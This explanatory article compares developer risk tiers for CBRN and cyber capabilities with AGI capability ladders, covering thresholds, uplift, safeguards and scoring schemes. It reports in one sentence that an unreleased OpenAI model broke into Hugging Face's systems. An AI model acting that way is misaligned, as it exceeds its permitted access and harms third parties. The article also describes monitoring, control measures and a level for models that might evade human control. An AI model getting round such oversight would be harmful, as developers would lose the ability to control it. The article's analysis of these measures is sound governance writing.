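# Why AI models reach high risk tiers while ranking far from AGI on general capability scales

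## How can a model be in a high risk tier and still be far from AGI?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, sort them into risk tiers under their own safety policies. A model enters a tier when it has, or may have, a specified hazardous ability, and the company must then apply the protections set for that tier. Researchers rank the same models by their progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. A model moves up their scales, called AGI ladders, by performing well across a wide range of human cognitive tasks.

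A model can stand high on one kind of scale and not on the other. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 along with a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company treated the reasoning version of the model as High in biology and chemistry, the tier for models that could help people with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon. Two months later Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% means AGI. (The match isn't exact. They tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, where software picks a faster or slower model for each question, so the reasoning version alone might have scored somewhat differently.)

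Both verdicts can be right. OpenAI asked whether the model might help someone cause one particular kind of severe harm, while Hendrycks and colleagues asked how much of a well-educated adult's thinking it could match. A yes to the first question implies very little about the answer to the second.

### How a company builds a risk tier

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the GPT-5 decision, defines "severe harm" as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI then looks for AI abilities that could plausibly lead to such harm and would let people do something they could not do with the tools of 2021. It tracks three areas on this basis (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), so a model's skill at poetry or tax law does not affect its risk tier.

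For each area, the company writes capability thresholds, which describe the ability that puts a model in a tier. OpenAI has two: a model reaches High if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

The High threshold in biology depends on how much a model could help novices. A novice here is someone with a basic technical background but no specialist weapons or laboratory expertise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of such a background. Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and a model that could supply some of it would increase the number of people who might succeed.

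Whether a model reaches a high risk tier depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A model that only recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. So even a high score on a biology exam isn't enough to determine a model's tier.

Anthropic has long organised its policy around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic describes classifiers that read both users' messages and the model's replies, and block a narrow class of dangerous CBRN material as it appears. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it elsewhere. One control limits how fast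 data can leave the company's secure systems, which makes the weights slow to steal because they are so large.

Anthropic deliberately kept these protections narrow. They target long, start-to-finish help with a weapon, and aren't meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or to address problems unrelated to CBRN. Anthropic's decision to apply them concerned one ability of Claude Opus 4 and was not a judgement of the model's overall intelligence.

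### One ability or many

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by the blogger Simon Willison in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues define it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Although the first definition is about work and the second is about cognition, a system can't meet either by excelling at only one thing.

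A single talent counts for little on the Hendrycks scale, which has ten domains worth ten points each. Natural science is worth two of the hundred points, within the general knowledge domain, and biology shares those two points with physics and chemistry. One sample question asks for the final electron acceptor in cellular respiration, which is undergraduate material at most. GPT-4, a model from 2023, already had both science points, yet OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. The science score therefore could not have reflected whatever changed OpenAI's mind between April and August. Hendrycks and colleagues intended something like this, since they set out to measure abilities that educated people commonly have and left specialised know-how to others.

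Some abilities that general intelligence requires may also matter less for risk. GPT-5 scored zero out of ten for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. That is a serious shortcoming for a general intelligence, but it probably matters much less to a person who wants advice on a failed laboratory procedure and can keep their own notes.

The definitions of High and AGI don't require a model to reach one before the other. A specialised biology system could in principle reach High with an AGI score near zero. A system that scored exactly 100% might fall short of High, since most well-educated adults could not coach a novice through making a pathogen. In practice, general scores and hazardous abilities can be expected to rise together, as they did between GPT-4 (27%, below High) and GPT-5, because developers train frontier models on a bit of everything.

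Google DeepMind's scale, set out by Morris and colleagues in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), grades how well a system performs separately from how general it is. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the Go-playing program AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" on this scale, while the general-purpose systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the lowest of the general levels. On a scale like this, a model can have one strong and dangerous skill and still rank far from AGI because it is weak in other areas.

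### What happens to doubt

Besides scope, the standard of evidence helps explain the difference, because a developer can place a model in a high risk tier without establishing that it meets the threshold. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which it designated High as a precaution. In the system card, OpenAI reported no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

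Anthropic had been in the same position three months earlier, when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed it. Its policy at the time called for stronger safeguards when a model reached a capability threshold, and also when the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. Under this "cannot rule out" standard, safeguards apply unless the evidence shows that the model is far enough below the threshold.

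A model gets a level on a general capability ladder only when tests show that it performs at that level. For a general system to reach Level 2, "Competent", on Google DeepMind's ladder, tests must show that it matches the median skilled adult across most tasks.

Suppose a new model answers written questions about laboratory work very well, but nobody has tested whether it helps real novices get further at the bench. A developer using the "cannot rule out" standard has to treat the missing trial as a reason for safeguards, while a researcher rating the model on a general capability scale has to leave the corresponding entry blank. The missing evidence raises the model's risk tier and holds down its capability rating, so some of the gap between the two may reflect a lack of testing rather than anything about the model.

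This asymmetry is defensible because the errors have such different consequences. People may die if a developer activates a risk tier too late, whereas activating it too early uses some computing power and sometimes blocks a legitimate question. Rating a model too generously on an AGI ladder results in a mistake in a paper. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rest on assumptions about weapon-making that are hard to test, and it rejects waiting for an attack before deciding how much protection is enough.

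Further testing can resolve doubt about whether a model belongs in a high risk tier, but it doesn't remove the difference in scope between that tier and a general capability scale. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed Claude Opus 4 to be below the threshold. Testing can also confirm the initial concern. OpenAI first judged that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, then ran more tests over several weeks and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it did. Even if someone had proved that GPT-5 could help a novice build a weapon, its score on the Hendrycks scale would still have been 57%, because the scale measures general capability.

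### Who writes the scales, and what they owe afterwards

Developers write the risk tiers, test their own models against them and decide which tier each model reaches. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests before release and send the findings to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. Company leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

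OpenAI commits to withholding a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, which can mean delaying the release, limiting who may use the model or switching features off. For a model rated Critical, the commitment to safeguards also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

These duties began as promises that companies made about their own conduct, and the companies can rewrite them. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's.

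Anthropic has loosened its promises more openly. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The version in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It still commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. A sceptic could fairly call all this self-regulation, though the classifiers are running and Anthropic pays for them.

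GovAI credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for frontier AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its safety practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Ladders come from a more mixed group of authors than tiers do. *A Definition of AGI* has 33 authors, most of them at universities and non-profit organisations, while Google DeepMind produced the Levels of AGI. Google DeepMind also writes tiers, so company authorship doesn't distinguish the two. Purpose distinguishes them better. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a newer framework, presents the problem as one of communication, because without good measurements researchers struggle to report progress and policymakers struggle to govern it.

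Nobody has to act when a model's score on a general capability scale rises from 57% to 60%, which may be why these scales have few of the formal procedures that surround risk tiers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about AGI, points out that no institutional procedure governs changes to the Levels of AGI or their benchmarks, so revision is left to the discretion of the institution that wrote them. This is mostly an inconvenience in a measuring tool, though it would be alarming in a document that triggered safeguards.

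A judgment that a model is AGI generally obliges no one to act, but OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was the one large exception. For years, it provided that Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison traces how the companies tried to make this clause workable. Press reports in December 2024 described a definition of AGI based on about $100 billion in profit rather than on a scale of cognitive ability, and in October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

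In 2025, the gap between the two kinds of scale was clear, but for the strongest models of late 2026 it is disputed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its first model at Critical in any area, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels in a well-known test of learning in unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI, because the test covers only closed environments with fixed rules.

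## What must a model be able to do to reach a high risk tier?

To enter OpenAI's High tier in biology, a model must be able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon that experts already know how to make. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set roughly the same threshold for their tiers, in different words.

### How developers word the biological thresholds

A complete threshold specifies who gets help, what the model helps them do, how much harm could follow, and what tools they would have without the model (the baseline). OpenAI's High threshold specifies all four. It covers models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For harm, it uses the definition of severe harm that OpenAI applies to all its tiers. OpenAI expects a model at this level to make attacks by terrorists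 and other non-state groups more likely and more frequent.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical tier in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ranks as most dangerous. OpenAI estimates that a new threat of this severity could cause millions of deaths. A model also reaches the tier if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved.

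Anthropic has reworded its thresholds since it activated ASL-3. Under its 2025 policy, a model reached the CBRN-3 threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it. The summary wording set no minimum level of harm. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, replaces CBRN-3 with a narrower threshold, CB-1, which still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds but covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that could help a student build nothing worse than a crude weapon able to injure a few people would arguably have met CBRN-3 but would not meet CB-1.

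OpenAI dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked areas in April 2025. It argued that building a working nuclear weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

A model reaches Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. In footnotes, Anthropic puts the number of these experts at perhaps a few hundred and specifies that the model would be helping a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and Anthropic measures the model's help against a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May "to better track the threat model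 of concern". Its 2025 counterpart, CBRN-4, was about helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind works under, has a single critical capability level for CBRN weapons. A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

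| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, a CBRN weapon | No minimum in the summary wording | Not stated in the summary wording |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
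| Anthropic, CB-2 (2026) | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Develop and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a new threat, or complete the engineering of a regulated or new one | Possibly millions of deaths | Tools of 2021 (from OpenAI's general criteria) |
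| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Carry out reference CBRN scenarios | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |

None of the three companies puts a number on how much help is enough. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the words "significantly" and "meaningful", and Google's "expected harm", the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, is only a little more precise. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%. The attack would be severe, but expected deaths rise by only 20 a year, and it is unclear from Google's definition whether that is enough. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

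The baselines, though they appear in footnotes, affect which models reach High. Because they are fixed in the past, equally capable models get the same rating whenever they are released. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the best rival on the market, the first model able to coach a novice would be High, but an equally capable one released a month later would not, because it would add nothing new. A fixed baseline also makes the threshold easier to reach every year, since any help that people could not have found in 2021 counts, even if they could now get it elsewhere.

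### What the thresholds leave out

A model can reach High, CB-1 or Google's critical level without being good at anything outside weapon-making. Definitions of AGI emphasise learning from experience, remembering earlier conversations, working without supervision and doing jobs that someone would pay for, but a model needs none of these abilities to reach those tiers.

The omissions make sense because these thresholds describe what a person and a model can do together, so the model has to supply only what the person lacks. An AGI ladder rates the model by itself.

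The higher tiers come closer to general intelligence. One of the two ways a model can reach Critical in biology is to do the laboratory engineering without human intervention, which requires a lot of autonomy. CB-2 also requires some breadth, but only within weapon-making, because Anthropic asks whether a team could complete design, testing, formulation and dissemination with the model in place of the specialist. Neither threshold requires a model to be able to write a legal brief or learn a new game.

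General ability influences when developers run their tests. Google considers general benchmarks, among other things, when it decides whether a new version of a model needs a fresh assessment. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic began full testing when a model had four times the "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) of the last model it had fully tested, or after six months of accumulated improvements. A jump in general ability gives a developer reason to test for dangerous abilities, but the model's risk tier depends on what the developer finds in each domain.

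### Why a novice needs less from a model than an expert does

People have already produced every known threat, or come close, and much of the underlying science is in papers and textbooks. To help a novice produce one, a model has to explain the science, adapt it to the novice's circumstances and work out why an attempt failed. None of this requires a new discovery, and many working scientists could do it too.

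In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks for novices is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. It therefore uses four question sets on these subjects as evidence of whether a model reaches the High tier.

One set has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. A model gets credit for an answer only if it picks every true statement from a list and no false ones. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.8%. Another set contains published laboratory protocols with serious errors added, and the model has to say how to fix them. Astra scored 41%, below the 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists, which was 54%. OpenAI still treats Astra as High because it passed the mark on the other three sets once OpenAI counted its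 refusals as correct answers. A model can evidently enter the tier without beating strong experts at every laboratory skill.

Helping an expert make a new weapon is harder. The expert already knows what's in the textbooks, so the model has to contribute something that even a good PhD scientist lacks. And because the weapon doesn't exist yet, there is no published protocol for the model to explain and no working design to check a proposed one against.

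OpenAI identifies creative thinking and the design of new pathogens as bottlenecks for the Critical tier, so its tests for that tier measure prediction. In one, the model predicts how single changes to a protein will affect its function. In another, it predicts which mutations will appear as a virus that infects bacteria evolves alongside its host's DNA. Astra did not reach the Critical mark on any of the four current tests. These tests cover only part of what an expert would need, but the contrast with Astra's troubleshooting results shows that a model's skill at troubleshooting and its skill at prediction can differ widely, even within biology.

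Broad textbook knowledge and good troubleshooting may therefore be enough for the lower tier, but they may also fall short, because a written answer about a failed cell culture helps only if the novice notices the failure, describes it accurately and has the manual skill to follow the advice. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies with real people could change its conclusion about Astra.

### Why one domain is enough

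OpenAI rates each domain separately and never averages the ratings, so a model's result in one domain does not raise or lower its rating in another. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but stayed below High in AI self-improvement.

To reach a high risk tier, a model needs only the capabilities for one route to serious harm. For someone planning to release a pathogen, it doesn't matter whether the model can hack. To define its critical capability levels, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each level at the "minimal set of capabilities" the model would need. General levels on an AGI scale, by contrast, require a broad range of capabilities.

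The same logic doesn't extend to the steps within a single route. OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and a novice who gets stuck at any of them has no weapon. OpenAI's High threshold requires that the model's help "enables" a novice to create the threat, so on a strict reading, a model that solves one stage but leaves the novice stuck at the next doesn't meet it. The model doesn't have to help equally at every stage, though, since people may be able to manage some alone.

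Each domain also has its own safeguards. A High rating in biology and chemistry requires OpenAI to prevent misuse before release and to protect the model from theft. A High rating in AI self-improvement requires only the protection against theft. A High rating in cybersecurity adds safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself when OpenAI deploys it widely inside the company. A High or Critical rating in any domain also requires OpenAI to report on its safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

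### What a placement obliges a developer to do

If a model is rated High in biology, OpenAI has to make a case that malicious users can't get dangerous help from it. The company can argue that the model refuses even when users try to trick it, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. To support the first argument, it might train the model to refuse, or filter dangerous material out of its training data. To support the second, it might use classifiers that check requests and replies, block some automatically and send others to human reviewers.

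Account controls support the other two arguments. OpenAI lists identity checks, permanent bans and measures to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Anthropic also uses account status to loosen restrictions, exempting some trusted users from its classifiers so that they can do legitimate work that would otherwise be blocked. For models at CB-1, the ASL-3 protections remain the minimum, and Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around its classifiers.

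These controls protect only the copy of the model that the company runs. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, so placing a model in a high tier also requires security measures. OpenAI's requirements include strict limits on access to the model, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits.

Developers decide how much security a model needs based on who they think would steal it. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 security standard to stop non-state attackers, and in May 2025 it amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. For its CBRN level, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which starts from level 2 of a scale by the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google reasons that the people who would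 gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons have modest resources, so they are unlikely to be good at stealing models.

By the same reasoning, security should be much stronger at CB-2, where the people of concern have money and expertise. Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's level 4 for the industry as a whole, but its own plan for CB-2 is more modest. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require a new, stricter set of safeguards, ASL-4, so the higher tier now adds less to the company's own commitments than that policy suggested.

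Google's conditions are the most flexible of the three. Google requires safeguards against CBRN misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, and it may consider competitors' models when deciding how much protection is enough. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker protections, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Competitors' models don't affect whether Google's model has reached the level, because that is judged against a fixed baseline.

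OpenAI's Critical tier has the most drastic consequence, because the company's framework commits it to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Astra was the first model to test this commitment, because of its cybersecurity abilities rather than its biological ones.

OpenAI found on August 7, 2026 that Astra might be Critical, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, including inside the company. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted access to them and began requiring alignment tests before employees could use a new version.

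After another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company also paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra. It delayed a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until August 28. Smaller-scale training continued under tighter controls, although a reader of the framework might have expected a complete halt.

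OpenAI's written rules have lagged behind these events. In April 2025, the company expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way, but OpenAI used the 2025 thresholds to rate Astra in September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

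### Google's tracked capability levels

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a tier above the one for novices, while Google has added one below it. Google DeepMind (2025) said the previous version of its framework had sharpened the critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment. That left less serious dangers without a level, so in April 2026 Google introduced "tracked capability levels" to cover some of them, including one for CBRN weapons and another for models that might be able to evade human control.

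The tracked level for CBRN weapons differs from the critical one only in the harm involved. At both levels, the model gives uplift to people with low to medium resources in reference scenarios, compared with a world without generative AI. A model reaches the tracked level when its help creates a material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". Google doesn't give a number of casualties for "significant" or "severe".

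Before externally releasing a model at the tracked level, Google must develop safeguards, test them and judge the remaining risk acceptable. At the critical level, Google must also produce a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk of severe harm far enough. Only for critical levels, Google recommends a specific security level and sets alert thresholds to indicate that a model is getting close.

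Under the new level, a model can trigger formal obligations at Google by helping with an attack too small to count as severe. OpenAI also protects against lesser harms, but it does so outside the Preparedness Framework, so they don't affect whether a model is rated High.

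## How do AGI ladders rank the same models?

In 2025, AGI ladders ranked the leading models well short of AGI because the ladders combine results from many abilities, and the models were weak in several. A model's exact rank depends on how the ladder combines those results. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" requires a standard of performance on most tasks, the Hendrycks scale adds up points, and a newer Google DeepMind framework compares a system with a sample of people on ten separate abilities.

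### Performance on most tasks

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the Levels of AGI in 2023, reviewed nine existing ideas of what AGI is. One was that the language models of the day already counted as AGI because they could discuss or attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues replied that a system that can't reliably get code or mathematics right doesn't yet perform well enough. They therefore grade performance as well as generality, which they define as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. They don't require physical skills, and they grade what a system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it in practice.

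| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Paid crowds of human workers online |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
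| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. To rate a system's English writing, for example, a tester would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI would therefore have to match the median chemist at chemistry, the median translator at translation, and so on for most other mental tasks. Hardly any human could do this, yet Morris and colleagues consider this level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI.

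Excelling at a few skills does not raise a system's general level. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models Emerging AGI overall.

Morris and colleagues don't specify what percentage of tasks counts as "most." They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required. They propose no benchmark and call their placement of example systems approximate. In practice, it is much easier to show that a system hasn't reached a level than that it has, because a tester only needs to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

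In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the Levels of AGI have only two columns, narrow and general, although generality comes in degrees. They argue that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know how general it is. Their scale has six grades. AlphaGo gets a 1 for mastering a single game, and a Waymo self-driving car gets a 2 for mastering a set of related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get a 3 because they work across several different kinds of task. A 4 requires most human cognitive domains, and a 5 all of them.

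The objection is valid for the table but less so for the definition behind it, since a "range of tasks" can be wider or narrower. The two columns don't show progress between levels. A language model that is Competent at 5% of tasks and one that is Competent at 40% are both Emerging AGI, so a model can improve a great deal without moving up. But a finer scale wouldn't have placed the models of 2025 much closer to the top. The Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scale is also coarse, giving the same generality grade to two chatbots released about a year and a half apart.

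The two columns also cause confusion because one model can appear in both. Morris and colleagues list language models as Competent Narrow AI for tasks such as short essays, and as Emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mentions only the first and says they denied that current systems had reached any level of AGI.

Morris and colleagues did not mean a low level to imply that a system was safe. They warned that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter, for example if it became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Below Expert AGI, they expected most of the risk to come from what people do with the systems, including deliberate misuse. They also leaned towards including tests of dangerous abilities in any future AGI benchmark and suggested matching some of them to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which would let readers see a model's risks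 next to its rank. They acknowledged that malicious developers could use such public tests as targets.

### Points out of a hundred

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure general capability as a number. They took their ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results, and adapted the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people.

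| Domain (ten points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

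GPT-5 fell 43 points short of AGI, and it lost 35 of them in five domains. It lost all ten points for memory storage, where the tests are simple for people, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or the ending of a story they read last week. It lost six points for memory retrieval, four because it still made up facts. It lost another six in vision, where it got no credit for spatial reasoning, such as rotating a shape in the mind, and six in working memory, mostly on sounds and images.

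GPT-5 lost the remaining seven points on speed. It could read, write and do simple arithmetic quickly, but it scored nothing on tasks such as reacting to a sound or drawing circles with a mouse. It seems odd that the speed tasks should count for as much as all of mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weightings could be reasonable, and say they chose equal weights to favour breadth. GPT-5 would still be a long way from AGI if the domains where it did worst were left out. It would have scored 54 out of 90, or 60%, without speed, and 54 out of 80, or about 68%, without speed or memory storage.

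A more serious problem with adding up points is that strength in mathematics can make up for having no memory in the total. That would be misleading if, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, a mind is like an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. They point out that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and would be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing a system's whole profile alongside its total.

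Hendrycks and colleagues are also strict about workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". Developers compensate for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of each task, and they reduce made-up facts by connecting the model to a search engine. The researchers think these methods hide weaknesses without removing them, and that long texts stop being enough when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. The distinction hardly matters for a risk tier, because a correct answer about a failed experiment helps a novice just as much if the model had to look it up.

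The scoring depends partly on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they set no fixed questions and expect different people to arrive at their own estimates. This makes it harder for a developer to inflate a score by training on the test, but a difference of a point or two means little. A gap of 43 points is large enough to remain despite some disagreement among graders.

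### A profile of ten percentiles

In 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included several people who had worked on the Levels of AGI proposed another method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The team criticized existing efforts, including the Hendrycks scale, for not covering all of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people.

The team divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic eight.

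Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that it could not have seen in training, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no single score.

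The human sample should represent adults who have finished upper secondary school, so its percentiles are very different from those in Levels of AGI. A model as good at chemistry as the median chemist would be at the 50th percentile for Morris and colleagues, but near the top of a sample in which most people last studied chemistry at school.

The team's description of a system depends, in effect, on its lowest percentile across the ten faculties. According to the team, a system below the median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half of the sample in each. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although the team would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

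Google DeepMind's framework doesn't yet show where GPT-5 or any other real model ranks. The paper profiles only three hypothetical systems, and the team says that good tests are lacking for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. If GPT-5's zero for memory storage on the Hendrycks scale carried over, the model would fall below the median in at least one faculty. But it might not carry over, because the team would test a whole system, including any built-in tools. A memory tool that Hendrycks and colleagues might dismiss as a workaround could therefore earn credit.

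Specialist biology is a small part of this scheme. The memory faculty includes semantic memory, which includes domain knowledge, and scientific knowledge is one of eight examples of domain knowledge. A model that knew far more virology than anyone in the sample would improve one of its ten percentiles, and perhaps a second if the problem-solving tests included some biology.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) turns the idea of a lowest score into a formal rule. It sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use. For each family *f*, a system's score *F(f)* is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. The system reaches a given level only if

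*F(f)* ≥ *θ(f)* for every family *f*,

where *θ(f)* is the pass mark for that family at that level. The rule is very strict, because it takes a minimum twice. One bad result sets the score for a family, and one bad family holds back the whole system.

Ladders that differ this much are arguably not measuring the same thing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the Levels of AGI, the Hendrycks scale and François Chollet's approach measure "three quantities" rather than giving three estimates of one. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. The paper also considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could establish that claim under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on human psychological testing or learning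 efficiency. One person chose and scored the definitions, so others might sort them differently.

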